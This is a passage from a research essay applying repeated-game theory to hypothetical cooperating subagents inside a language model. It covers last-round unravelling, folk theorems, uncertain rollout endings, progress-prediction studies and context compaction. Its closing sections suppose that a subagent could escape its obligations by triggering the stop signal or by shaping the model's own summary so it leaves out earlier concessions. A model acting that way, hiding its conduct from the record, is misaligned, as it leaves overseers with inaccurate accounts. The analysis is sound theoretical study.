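
The proof starts from the position just before the last round. If the books have balanced in every round so far, nobody holds any money to spend on the final trade. Parties who can still leave will take part only if they expect to gain from that trade alone. The last round is therefore a single bargain, to which Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies. This holds however many earlier trades succeeded, provided there is still some chance in the last round that neither party can be sure whether a trade is worthwhile.

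Outside finance removes the problem, because a banker can collect money early and spend it at the end. In the two-round case with unrelated values, the worst-placed buyer and seller each expect to gain 1/6 in the second round, so each will pay 1/6 to join. Together they pay 1/3, the amount the banker must add over the two rounds.

Commitment also works. If the parties sign up at the start and can't leave later, they can't refuse the last trade just because it looks bad for them on its own. The budget can then balance in every round.

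A network has something like commitment built in, because no head or circuit can leave it. But a subagent could still stop cooperating, for example by pushing for its preferred wording regardless of any arrangement. Fixed weights would prevent this only if they included circuitry that could overrule the subagent.

### Whether everything unravels

The theorem on the last round rules out a perfect outcome, but it doesn't determine how much the parties lose. In the prisoner's dilemma, they can lose all the benefits of cooperation. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both players cheat. Since they will cheat then whatever happens, nothing deters cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

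Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, found that this unravelling isn't typical. Under fairly weak conditions, players in a long enough game with a known end can come close to any feasible average payoff that gives each of them more than they could secure alone. The main condition is that the single-round game has more than one equilibrium, so that players can end in a better or a worse one.

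For example, suppose two players get 4 each if both keep a deal and 1 each if both break it. If only one breaks it, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. They also have a fallback that gives them 3 each if both choose it, but nothing to either if only one does. In a single round, both breaking the deal is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing the fallback. The players can agree to keep the deal until the last round, then choose the fallback if no one has cheated or break the deal if someone has. A player who cheats in the second-last round gains 1 and then loses 2, so the deal holds in every round but the last.

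Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, explains why the final stretch takes up only a small share of a long game. The stretch only has to be long enough to deter cheating just before it, so it doesn't get longer as the game does.

Smith also shows that one player with two possible endings may be enough. In a three-player example, only the third player's payoff can vary in the last round. The promise of a good ending can get that player to act against their short-term interest near the end, which changes the payoff the second player can get. The second and third players can then influence the first. Because this chain takes time to build, no threat can affect the first player's equilibrium payoff unless the game lasts at least 19 rounds. If no such chain can reach a player, that player gets the same payoff as in a single round, however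 long the game lasts.

These theorems assume that players see each other's moves and know each other's payoffs, so they don't apply directly to games with private information. But the trading game in which both sides write down a price also has a good and a bad equilibrium. In the bad one, the seller always writes 1, the buyer always writes 0, and they never trade. In principle, the prospect of ending in the bad equilibrium could discourage traders from lying in earlier rounds.

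The theorems are hard to apply to a rollout because its rounds differ greatly in importance. In the theorems, the ending matters little because a few final rounds barely change a long average. In a rollout, the model's final answer may matter more than all the reasoning before it, especially if training rewarded only the answer. Having more at stake at the end makes a threat stronger, but it also makes losses there more serious.

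### An ending that the model chooses

A rollout usually has no fixed last step, because the network itself sets the probability of the stop signal. The parts may therefore lack the information to determine when the rollout will end.

Economists often treat the discount factor as the chance that the game continues. If a rollout had the same small chance of ending after every token and lasted 5,000 tokens on average, its discount factor would be 0.9998. For values that last 100 steps on average, the earlier formula then requires an average length of 101 steps, compared with 160 when the length is fixed.

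That still assumes a banker or a binding commitment. Skrzypacz and Toikka also give a condition for endless trade with neither, when everyone can see all claims and payments. In the same example, this condition works out to an average length of about 378 steps. It is stricter because it must hold even after both parties have reached very favourable positions. They then expect large gains for some time, and either could seek a better price by pretending that its luck had changed.

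The chance of stopping isn't constant, however. It is close to zero in the middle of a sentence and high once the answer is complete. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, show how much this can matter. In their example, two players earn 2 each per round if they cooperate and nothing if they both cheat. A lone cheat gets 5 and the other player loses 3. The chance of another round starts near 1 and gradually falls towards 1/2, so the game has no last round. Late in the game, future cooperation is worth about

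2 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2

Cheating gains a player 3, which is more than the player later loses by it. The players therefore never cooperate, even at the start, when the end is probably far away. If a player who cheats alone gets 4 instead of 5, cheating gains only 2 and cooperation becomes possible. Cooperation therefore requires both an uncertain ending and enough to gain from later rounds, even when the rollout is most likely to stop.

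Benoît and Krishna also discuss work by Bernheim and Dasgupta on games in which the chance of another round falls to zero. Cooperation can survive in some of these games if players can make their favours as small as they like and the chance doesn't fall too fast. Even a tenfold drop every round is slow enough. Cooperation fails if the players have only a few fixed options and the single-round game has one equilibrium. Subagents can probably do each other very small favours, because the scores they influence vary continuously, although the software eventually has to pick one token.

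Slight uncertainty about when the game ends is sometimes enough to make cooperation possible. In *Cooperation in Repeated Games*, Neyman (1999) considers players who almost certainly know the exact number of rounds but lack complete common knowledge of it. Common knowledge means that everyone knows the number, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without limit. In the prisoner's dilemma, an exponentially small departure from common knowledge is enough to allow cooperation.

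The unravelling argument also assumes that players calculate exactly. According to Benoît and Krishna, cooperation can last almost to the end if players settle for nearly the best they could get, or if each has a small chance of becoming indifferent to the outcome near the end. A circuit does what training made it do. It doesn't recalculate at each step whether cheating has become profitable, so it would cheat near the end only if training had favoured that.

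### Do models know when they will stop?

In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) tested whether a model's activations can be used to predict how far through its reasoning it is. They divided solutions to maths problems into ten equal parts and trained a simple classifier to predict which part a token came from, using the residual stream at that token. The best classifiers were right 30–31% of the time for two smaller models and 36% for Qwen3-4B, compared with 10% for guessing, and their errors were mostly small. Their predictions were most confident near the beginning and the end.

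On solutions longer than 16,000 tokens, the best accuracies for the three models ranged from 14% to 25%. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues caution that the classifiers may partly detect how many tokens the model has written rather than how much work remains. A reading taken less than a third of the way up the network was nearly as accurate as one from the middle, so low layers seem to contain much of this information too.

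The text often determines the ending more closely than these scores suggest. The researchers had the same model finish each partial solution eight times. For Qwen3-4B, the share of the work already done differed from its average by only 6.5% in relative terms. In a 5,000-token solution, that makes the stopping point uncertain by roughly 300 tokens. Yet when they trained the same model to report its progress as a percentage, its best version was wrong by 16 percentage points on average.

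In *The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models*, Rufail, Huang and colleagues report a more regular signal. They found a pattern in the activations of Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Qwen that completes one turn over a chain of reasoning. The result should be read with some caution, because their statistical method can also produce a smooth curve from a slow, steady drift.

There is better evidence that models use a signal of this kind. Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, found a representation of progress and shortened the reasoning by altering it. In some cases the model reached the same correct answer with a sixth of the tokens. Anthropic describes a related behaviour in coding agents, "context anxiety", in which some models start wrapping up their work early as they approach their own estimate of the input limit.

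If parts of the network can influence when the rollout stops, stopping is a move in the game. A subagent that owes others a favour could avoid returning it by raising the score of the stop signal, and the others have much less reason to trust it if it can do this. A subagent that expects a favour in return could try to prolong the rollout. The models of random endings don't cover these cases, because in those models no player controls the end.

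### How much of the record survives

A language model often writes thousands of tokens of reasoning on a single problem, and sometimes tens of thousands. In one test by Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues, a version of Qwen3-4B wrote at most 16,000 tokens on each of 630 maths problems and more than 16,000 on each of another 40.

Much of this text may come too late to affect the answer, as the experiments by Scalena and colleagues suggested. *DyCon* (2026) used another language model to find the step at which the correct answer first appeared. The median position of that step was 33% of the way through for QwQ-32B and 43% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507. The later steps may still be useful, since a model may need to check its answer, but the number of steps overstates how many decisions are still open.

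Coding agents run for much longer, but each session is a chain of rollouts. The sessions that Fan and colleagues analysed averaged about 83 requests, and stored activations could carry over from one request to the next only where the text stayed the same.

The earlier text in an agent's input often doesn't stay the same. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) compares three ways of keeping the input manageable. Compaction replaces older text with a summary, tool clearing deletes old results from tools such as file searches, and memory saves selected information outside the input. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* also mentions deleting old blocks of the model's reasoning. Developers use these methods partly because models have a maximum input length and partly because a very long input can make a model less reliable, a problem known as context rot.

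These methods affect a record of conduct differently. Deleting old reasoning removes what may be the only written account of a concession. The software also has to recompute the keys and values after the deletion from the shortened text, which removes any trace the deleted reasoning had left in them.

A summary can preserve a record only if the record is in words. A single number, such as the balance of Athey and Miller's account, would fit easily, but someone would have to include it. The model usually writes the summary, so the subagents that benefited from earlier concessions could influence whether it mentions those concessions.

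Compaction can therefore act as an ending even though the task continues. If a subagent can tell that the input is nearly full and expects the summary to leave out its debts, it has the same reason to cheat as a player in the last round.
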